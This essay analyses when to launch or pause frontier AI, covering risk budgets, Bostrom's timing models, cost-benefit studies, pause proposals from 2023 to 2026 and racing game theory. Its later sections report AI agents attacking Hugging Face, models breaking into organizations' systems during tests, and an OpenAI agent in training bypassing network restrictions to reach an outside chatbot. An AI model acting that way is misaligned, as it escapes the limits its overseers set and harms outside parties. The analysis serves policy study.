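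Unlike emitted carbon dioxide, which stays in the air, a risk that doesn't come true leaves nothing behind. A developer that had used up its risk budget without an accident could say that the danger had passed and ask for a new budget. An optimizer would have to take this argument seriously, because only future risks affect the expected value of the next decision. But if the regulator agreed every time, the budget would never stop anyone. A cap on total risk works only if the government commits to it in advance and keeps counting past risks that caused no accident.

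A single developer can use up the whole risk budget at once, whereas no country can do this with the carbon budget. Even China, which emits more fossil carbon dioxide than any other country, would take about 12 years at its present rate to emit the remaining 150 billion tonnes alone. A developer that released one model with a 1 per cent risk would use up a budget of 1 per cent in a day. Other developers could not restore the budget by being more careful, so a regulator would have to check each model before its release, and before training if training itself was dangerous. The regulator would also have to reduce existing developers' shares whenever a new one entered the market, because under a fixed cap for each developer, going from three developers to six would double the total risk allowed.

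## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

A risk budget caps the danger from AI but doesn't count the harm done by waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures both harms in years of human life and looks for the launch date that gives people the most years. About 170,000 people die every day, so he doesn't regard a world without superintelligence as safe. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

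Bostrom counts only people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. The loss from human extinction is then the remaining years of about eight billion people, and it excludes the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives in his case for maxipok. All his results depend on this restriction, and he leaves an analysis that includes future people for later work.

### The go/no-go test

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

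(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

The limit is lower if the benefit is smaller. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if those 60 years were also twice as good. The calculation assumes that everyone would receive the new treatments.

### How long to wait

A delay gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the probability of catastrophe starts at p<sub>0</sub> and falls at a continuous rate r. The death rate is m<sub>0</sub> before the launch (1/40 a year) and m<sub>1</sub> after a successful one (1/1,400). If the launch happens at time t, the expected remaining lifespan is

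(1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>) ÷ m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup> × (1 − p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>) ÷ m<sub>1</sub>

The first part is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The total is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

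If the risk is already lower than this, the best time is now.

Suppose a launch carries a 20 per cent risk of death. During another year of delay, 2.5 per cent of people die, each of whom would have had an 80 per cent chance of surviving a launch and going on to a very long life. The delay therefore lowers the average person's chance of that life by about 2 percentage points, and it is worthwhile only if the year's safety work cuts the risk by at least that much.

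The table uses Bostrom's formula to give the best delay in years.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None | 0.6 |
| 20% | None | None | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | None | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 31 | 21 | 15 | 10 | 4.8 |

Safety progress can favour an early launch if it is very fast, because researchers soon finish most of the work, or if it is very slow, because people die during the wait while safety barely improves. Long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful.

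The best launch date in the model can still carry a high risk. If the chance that a launch kills everyone starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is in 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. Launching then gives an expected lifespan of 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. Waiting 60 years would cut the risk to about 2 per cent, but expected lifespan would be only about 336 years because more than three quarters of the people alive today would die before the launch.

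### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then changes what the years are worth. The next table shows how this affects the same example.

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 15 years | 23% |
| Same discount, with life twice as good after launch | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Same again, but each extra year adds less value than the one before | About 9 years | 31% |

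Discounting favours a longer wait because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. A better life after launch favours a shorter wait, but only up to a point. If the initial risk is 95 per cent, the best delay is about 12 years even for an infinitely good life, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, so in the last row Bostrom applies a typical measure of this reluctance from health economics.

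The best date also differs from person to person. In the version without discounting, someone with ten years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor generally gain from an earlier launch, and that a government that prioritizes the worst off should prefer an earlier date than a government that treats everyone's gains equally.

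Better medicine would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then cause as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now. This supports differential technological development, since research on ageing could allow more time for research on AI safety.

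### Moving fast, then pausing

In a more elaborate model, Bostrom divides the wait into the time before anyone can build a deployable superintelligence and a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects the fastest safety progress at the start of the pause, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. Very rapid progress might last for weeks or months, and fast progress for about another year. After that, the easier problems would be solved and each month of waiting would achieve less.

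Under these assumptions, the best pause is usually a few months or a few years. In some scenarios, speeding up development is worthwhile because it brings this productive period sooner. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom also models safety tests. The developer initially considers seven levels of risk equally likely, ranging from 1 to 99 per cent and averaging 50 per cent. It runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40 per cent. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. The developer therefore does better with a launch rule that responds to test results than with a fixed launch date.

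These results depend on guesses about how fast safety will improve and on the assumption that dangerous systems are more likely to fail tests. The opportunistic system that Yudkowsky fears would pass those tests, so the developer would launch it sooner.

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. If only some countries take part, AI development may move to less careful developers. An exemption for national security could push development into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance suddenly when the pause ends. Governments might also build a repressive system to enforce the pause, or keep extending the pause until it became permanent.

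Bostrom thinks many of these dangers are smaller if the leading developer pauses on its own and uses its lead for safety work, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates such leads at a few months, far short of the nine years his formula gives for some high-risk cases. A longer pause would need government action or an international agreement, which he considers more likely to go wrong. He sees some room for a short agreed halt to large training runs in the United States and China, perhaps with inspectors.

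### Binder's rule and the choice of whose loss counts

Bostrom cites a simpler model that Damon Binder published in 2021, which makes it easier to see how the answer depends on what people are trying to protect. Let h be the background hazard rate, the yearly chance of losing what matters while waiting. If the risk of launching falls as p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>, the chance of getting safely through both the wait and the launch is

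e<sup>−ht</sup> × (1 − p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>)

Write p for the risk at the moment of launch. A little more waiting raises the chance of success at the rate r × p, because the launch becomes safer, and lowers it at the rate h × (1 − p), because disaster may come first. The two are equal when

p = h ÷ (h + r)

Under the model, people should wait until the risk has fallen to this level. The table is based on a 20 per cent risk for a launch today and an r of 20 per cent a year.

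| What counts as the loss while waiting | h per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The death of a person alive today | 2.5% | 11% | About 3 years |
| Human extinction from other causes | 0.1% (assumed) | 0.5% | About 18 years |
| Extinction, or a pause that becomes permanent | 1% (assumed) | 4.8% | About 7 years |

These are illustrations, and they leave out the value of the years people live before the launch. Including those years, as Bostrom does, hardly changes the first answer.

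The choice of whose loss counts can matter more than the estimate of AI risk. Someone who counted only ordinary deaths would wait 11 years even if a launch today were certain to kill everyone, while someone concerned with human survival would wait 18 years at a risk of only 20 per cent. The risk estimate still matters, because at the 0.12 per cent that the sceptics gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, launching at once would be the best choice in every row of the table.

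The last row applies only to people who, like Bostrom, count permanent stagnation as a catastrophe. For everyone else, the wait is 18 years.

The rule also implies that safety research can increase the danger by making a risky launch attractive. A government that fears a war may face a higher hazard than humanity does, and so accept a riskier launch. Suppose its hazard is 1 per cent a year, and a new safety method cuts the risk of launching from 6 per cent to 4. The government would now launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was 0.5 per cent.

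### Jones on growth and safety spending

The economist Charles Jones studies a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), but the benefit in his basic model is income rather than longer life. AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction for as long as society runs it. A planner decides when to switch it off and keep the gains.

The planner should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the extinction risk, which here is ten. Jones starts with a value of six. This value rises as people grow richer because extra income means less to them.

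| Value of extra income | Annual extinction risk | Years of running AI | Total extinction risk | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (logarithmic utility) | 1% | 40 | 33% | About 55 times the start |
| Falls faster | 1% | About 4.5 | 4% | About 1.6 times the start |
| Either | 2% | 0 | 0% | No change |

The result is very sensitive to how quickly extra income loses its value, and doubling the annual risk is enough to rule AI out. As Bostrom notes, planners in Jones's model accept much more total risk if AI also lowers death rates, because people who are already rich gain little from more consumption but still want to live longer.

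In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones asks how much society should spend on making AI safer. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the risk were spread over 20 years, removing it would justify spending about 5 per cent of output a year.

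That estimate assumes that the money removes the risk completely. When Jones allows for uncertainty about how well safety spending works, spending at least 1 per cent of output a year is still worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. The best amount can be zero if the risk is very low or the spending does little to reduce it. In Bostrom's models, risk falls as time passes, whereas in Jones's model society has to pay to reduce it and so can become safer without waiting as long.

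### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also make a case that doesn't depend on future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they get a risk of at least 17 per cent over a century. That gives the average American about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

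They propose a package of measures costing the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and suppose that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has three steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 of 330 million people in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
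3. If the whole benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it by 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which makes the benefit more than five times the cost.

Nobody has measured how much the package would reduce the risk. With these cautious figures, it would have to cut the risk by at least 0.06 percentage points to cover its cost. Most of the money is for preventing pandemics. The listed measures total about $320 billion, of which AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, so the calculation supports a broad programme better than any particular AI policy.

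Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should promote this kind of analysis in politics. Voters would reject a government that sacrificed pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in existential risk, but they might accept spending that benefits them. Bostrom also counts only living people, yet his models often favour an early launch because he assumes that a successful one would give them more than a thousand extra years of life. Without that assumption, concern for people alive today mostly supports spending more on safety.

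### Objections and replies

Olle Häggström, who answered Munthe on existential risk, thinks Bostrom's paper is dangerous because it considers only living people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) complains that Bostrom can make a striking case for rushing ahead and then, when challenged, say that he was only working out what one perspective implies. Bostrom does write that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that the person-affecting view isn't his overall view but may be part of a sensible one. He also argued that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

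A small concern for future generations would still change the results considerably. In the example with an initial risk of 50 per cent, if people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine. The risk at launch would then fall from 32 per cent to 16. Even people who care mostly about themselves might therefore reject Bostrom's dates.

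Häggström also objects that Bostrom values years of good life and ignores most of what people want. He expects that if someone offered them a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse, most would think the offer absurd. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but suggests that it roughly cancels out, since young people want their grandparents to live to see the launch while grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe. That answer doesn't cover people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died.

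Häggström's most practical objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but a developer that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone. Requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison strengthens this objection, because doctors need a competent patient's permission even for an operation that would clearly lengthen the patient's life.

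One online commenter challenged the model using a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of people killed. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 per cent of humanity and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. Average remaining life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now, so the launch would pass the go/no-go test. Nearly everyone would call that launch monstrous, but a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is arguably worse, because in the first case the survivors could have children and rebuild.

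Bostrom replied that the simple test shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not what level of risk is acceptable, and that his later models include more factors. He also thought that killing a randomly chosen part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same, and that the killing would leave very unequal outcomes. These are reasonable answers about the 97 per cent figure. But the commenter pointed out that launching at a high risk can also be the better option under the later models, and few people would approve a launch that was certain to kill 32 per cent of humanity. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is also weaker for a developer that knows the risk and decides to launch.

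Bostrom has continued to defend the paper in interviews. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) reports that he called himself a worried optimist and repeated that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports that on a podcast released on 19 November 2026, he gave a life expectancy of 1,200 to 1,400 years and called it "maybe" a "quite conservative lower bound". According to the article, neither the paper nor the interview offers clinical evidence that people could live that long.

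Bostrom's timing would barely change if his figure for life expectancy after launch were too low. In the basic version of the example with an initial risk of 50 per cent, raising that figure from 1,400 years to 14,000 shortens the best delay only from 8.8 years to 8.3. If superintelligence left ageing largely untreated and raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the best delay would be about 30 years.

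## Proposals to pause or slow frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Bostrom's calculations mostly favour a short pause just before developers release a superintelligence. Most people who have publicly called for a pause since 2023 wanted it to start earlier, and some wanted one with no fixed end.

### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*), but no leading developer paused.

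Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He writes that looking for alignment problems in that year's models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is a fair point about alignment research, but governments could have used a six-month pause to start on the audit and reporting rules they were still writing in 2026.

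In October 2025 the institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted to prohibit superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Ramesh set similar conditions for Bt brinjal. In a poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64 per cent of Americans believed nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

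A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty to put such a prohibition into effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training took about four times the permitted number of operations.

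Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and put pressure on countries that stayed outside. Anyone with more than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable.

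In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this let people sign without deciding whether the time to intervene had come. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

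OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, as Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Amodei's September essay went further and called for an immediate slowdown. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He wanted outside evaluators in every frontier company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

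| Proposal | Trigger | Scope | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | A race to train systems beyond GPT-4 | Training of more powerful systems | At least six months | Time, once developers have agreed safety protocols |
| Statement, October 2025 | The prospect of superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Not fixed | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
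| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Alignment research that is far behind capabilities | Large training runs and some research | Potentially decades | A way to build superintelligence without catastrophic risk |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Companies close to automating AI research | Only the tools for slowing down | None | Not applicable |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Faster progress, and the Hugging Face attack | The rate at which frontier models improve | He hopes for an extra year or two | Safety work that keeps up, as outside evaluators confirm |

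### What the companies did

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this promise in February. Under its new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests, halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

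On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then announced a pause in other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

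Those pauses all followed a specific failure or a bad test result, but Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model did not, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if its security and alignment work is not ready in January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

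Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training a new frontier model, during which staff may use the model for safety work but not for research that would make its successors more capable. Six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But the company released two new frontier models in November, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out, so its slowdown has so far affected future models more than current products.

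### Government positions since September

In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI. The US and Chinese governments have nevertheless agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

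Congress may be more willing to act, since Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and their leaders have supported calls for an AI law, according to Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Trump could still veto it. A lawsuit against five AI companies seeks to stop AI development. The plaintiffs can cite real incidents, which Sancho and Wagner could not, but they would still have to persuade a court that the larger danger is credible.

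On 30 November Amodei published his own outline for a law. It would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Authorities could also block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk or lacked adequate safeguards. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but an agency with these powers could impose one on individual models.

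Critics object to giving officials that much power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as complaining that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in line. Le Pogam also thinks that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would protect them from competition. The first complaint is partly fair, since an agency that can extend every wait could turn a slowdown into a ban. The second is weaker, because the proposed rules apply to companies at or near the frontier, and few small companies are.

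### What each rule advises

Under the Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle, governments may order a pause without proof of danger, but they don't have to. The European Commission's version requires the pause to be proportionate and open to review, which favours waiting for safety tests over a general halt. The Wingspread Statement's version would stop frontier models until developers had proved them safe, much as the 2025 statement on superintelligence would stop its development.

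An impact assessment rule justifies a delay only for as long as it takes to study a model and its alternatives. According to Mynavi News, Amodei's outline would require developers to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model. That would be much earlier than the American state laws mostly require.

Bishop's safe minimum standard supports a halt before people lose the ability to regain control at a reasonable cost. That point might be full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei's waiting period is meant to keep developers from reaching it. A government could make an exception if stopping had an unacceptable social cost, but whoever wanted the exception would have to show that it did.

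The non-declining capacity rule allows a pause of any length, but requires one only if new models would destroy more skill, or more of society's other wealth, than they added.

An adaptive manager would stop after each model, study it and then decide whether to continue. METR expects a full investigation of an incident to take weeks or months, so Anthropic's 14 days are probably too short, and 60 to 90 days are more realistic. An indefinite halt would end most of the learning. However, if the next model could be the first whose failure would be irreversible, the manager has no reason to run the trial, because nobody could use its result.

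Funtowicz and Ravetz, who developed post-normal science, would want a pause long enough for people outside the industry to examine the evidence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a related objection to Amodei's plan. He doubts that an industry racing for customers and investors should police itself, and Anthropic is currently winning that race.

The maxipok rule supports any temporary pause that makes existential catastrophe less likely, even one that lasts for centuries. It opposes a pause that would mainly help less careful developers take the lead.

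Anthropic's 14-day rule is a small example of differential technological development, because it delays capability research but exempts safety work. A halt that also stopped alignment researchers from using the best models would be harder to defend.

Under a risk budget, developers would have to stop once they had used up their share of the permitted risk. With a budget of 1 per cent, a launch with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe would have to wait until safety work had cut the risk to what remained of the budget.

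In Bostrom's basic model, when launching superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk, a six-week delay is worthwhile if it cuts that risk by about a quarter of a percentage point. Anthropic's six-week delay is not directly comparable, because a rival might still launch on the original date.

| Rule | Pause it supports | Burden of proof | What ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution, European Commission | A provisional and proportionate one | Case by case | New evidence |
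| Precaution, Wingspread | A halt to frontier models | On the developer | Proof of safety |
| Impact assessment | A delay before training or release | On the developer, who writes the study | A decision based on the study |
| Safe minimum standard | A halt before control becomes too expensive to regain | On whoever wants an exception | A safe margin of human control, or an exception |
| Non-declining capacity | Any length allowed, but seldom required | On public bodies, to show that nothing essential declines | It need not end |
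| Adaptive management | A short wait after each model | On whoever wants to run the next trial | Good enough monitoring results |
| Post-normal science | Time for public review | Shared, with the evidence open to outsiders | A decision after that review |
| Maxipok | Any temporary pause that lowers existential risk | On nobody: the best estimate decides | Further delay no longer lowers the risk |
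| Differential development | A slowdown of dangerous work only | On whoever chooses which work is safer | Defences that are ready |
| Risk budget | A halt when the budget runs out | On the developer, before outside assessors | A risk that fits the remaining budget |
| Timing model | Usually months or a few years | On nobody: the best estimate decides | Further delay would do more harm than good |

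The two templates do not correspond neatly to caution and speed. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9. Someone who follows maxipok would accept that pause, or a much longer one, for the same reduction. Under Bostrom's model for people alive today, the pause would not be worthwhile, because about 22 per cent of them would die during it and their average chance of living to see a successful launch would fall from 90 per cent to about 71.

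A regulator who follows the European Commission's guidelines might reject the halt too, if mandatory testing could reduce risk by nearly as much at a much lower cost. The two templates reverse positions on a permanent ban. Maxipok rules it out because it would mean permanent stagnation, but a steward who only has to keep capacity from declining could accept it.

### Rivals who keep going

A pause may achieve little if other developers continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Anthropic's slowdown hasn't stopped its competitors. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

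The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi answers that the fear of authoritarian states taking the lead is an objection to a pause without China, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everyone. Amodei's other objections to a pause, AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, would still apply to a universal one.

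Roussel and colleagues calculate when a pause is in a state's own interest. In their model, two states compete for superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, while one that pauses and still wins has none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a loss of control costs both states C. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

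C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e<sup>−B</sup>) × q − 1

If the rival races, the state should still pause when

C ≥ sW ÷ (1 − s) × (e<sup>B</sup> − 1) × q − 1

Here s = 0.85 is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both states choose the same policy. B measures how much racing helps against a state that pauses. It equals (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The table applies the formulas to two equally capable states.

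| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C of at least 1.6 | C of at least 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to pause if it trusts the other to pause, and to race otherwise. Above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does.

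When one state is ahead, the weaker state is harder to persuade to pause. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning and the first row's other assumptions hold, it should pause even against a racing rival once C passes about 1.4. The weaker state joins only when C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. An agreement would therefore have to offer the weaker state something, such as a share in the benefits of safe AI.

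The model may make pausing look better than it is. In it, a pause removes all risk and still lets one of the states win, so it describes a delay for safety work, not a ban. The model also assumes that a state can reduce the risk of racing only by slowing down. If a state believed it could gain the same speed with only a 1 per cent risk, the 1.6 in the first row would rise to about 38. Two governments could agree on how terrible a loss of control would be and still disagree about pausing because they assign it different probabilities.

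Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, when several countries founded AI safety institutes, and Trump's response in 2026 counts against their view. Two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the moratorium.

### Rival companies and hidden models

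In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed, while safety advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and fall at a rate β as its rival's rises.

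Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does. Whether the firms can sustain it without a regulator depends on the effective hazard, which summarizes how dangerous a race would be if it began with capability and safety level:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
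- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

When α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at nine tenths of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A smaller danger is then enough to make firms hold back, because keeping pace with safety hardly slows them down. Better safety research can therefore make a slowdown easier to agree on as well as making AI safer.

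In the middle range, a firm that slows down alone may end up worse off. In one example, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 if it slows until its rival catches up and then races, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but the firm has no reason to accept it unless its rival will slow down too.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that races unnoticed for a year while safety advances at half speed gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. With the same profit figures, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the longest detection delay the firms can tolerate is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that embedded evaluators would help by revealing internal progress early. This is a reason to want evaluators even if one distrusts Anthropic, but thezvi reports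 that the companies have not given evaluators the full access promised.

In Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, by contrast, expects research to continue at its present speed but thinks companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse, but it would also widen the gap between what companies have and what their rivals can see, and pacing fails when that gap grows.

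A pause also doesn't end the danger at once if existing models are ahead of safety. If safety is a year of full-speed work behind capability and advances at half speed, the firms have to stop for two years before it catches up, and they remain at risk throughout. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumed that only further development was dangerous, so stopping removed the risk immediately. The Hugging Face attack fits the later model better, since the agents did the damage while OpenAI was running models it had already trained.

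Both firms in the model know how dangerous a race would be, but real companies have to guess. A company that estimates the hazard at 0.4 would race even if its rival estimated it at 2. On the other hand, the firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster. Real executives who also care about everyone else's lives have more reason to hold back than those firms do.

### Stockpiled chips and pauses that never end

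Chips that pile up during a pause could cause the sudden advance that Bostrom warns about. If computing power quadrupled every year, as in Gan's scenario, developers would have sixteen times as much after a two-year halt. They could use some of it for safety research, but they could also use it for a training run far larger than any before, with no intermediate models to learn from.

Scher and colleagues would deal with the stockpile by tracking every new AI chip and inspecting how people use it, which is more practical because a few companies make nearly all of these chips. Better algorithms are harder to control. They would let developers train more capable models within the same limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so the treaty also restricts research. Inspectors would enforce that restriction partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Amodei's approach largely avoids the problem,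 since developers would keep training models and using their chips, but it gains much less time.

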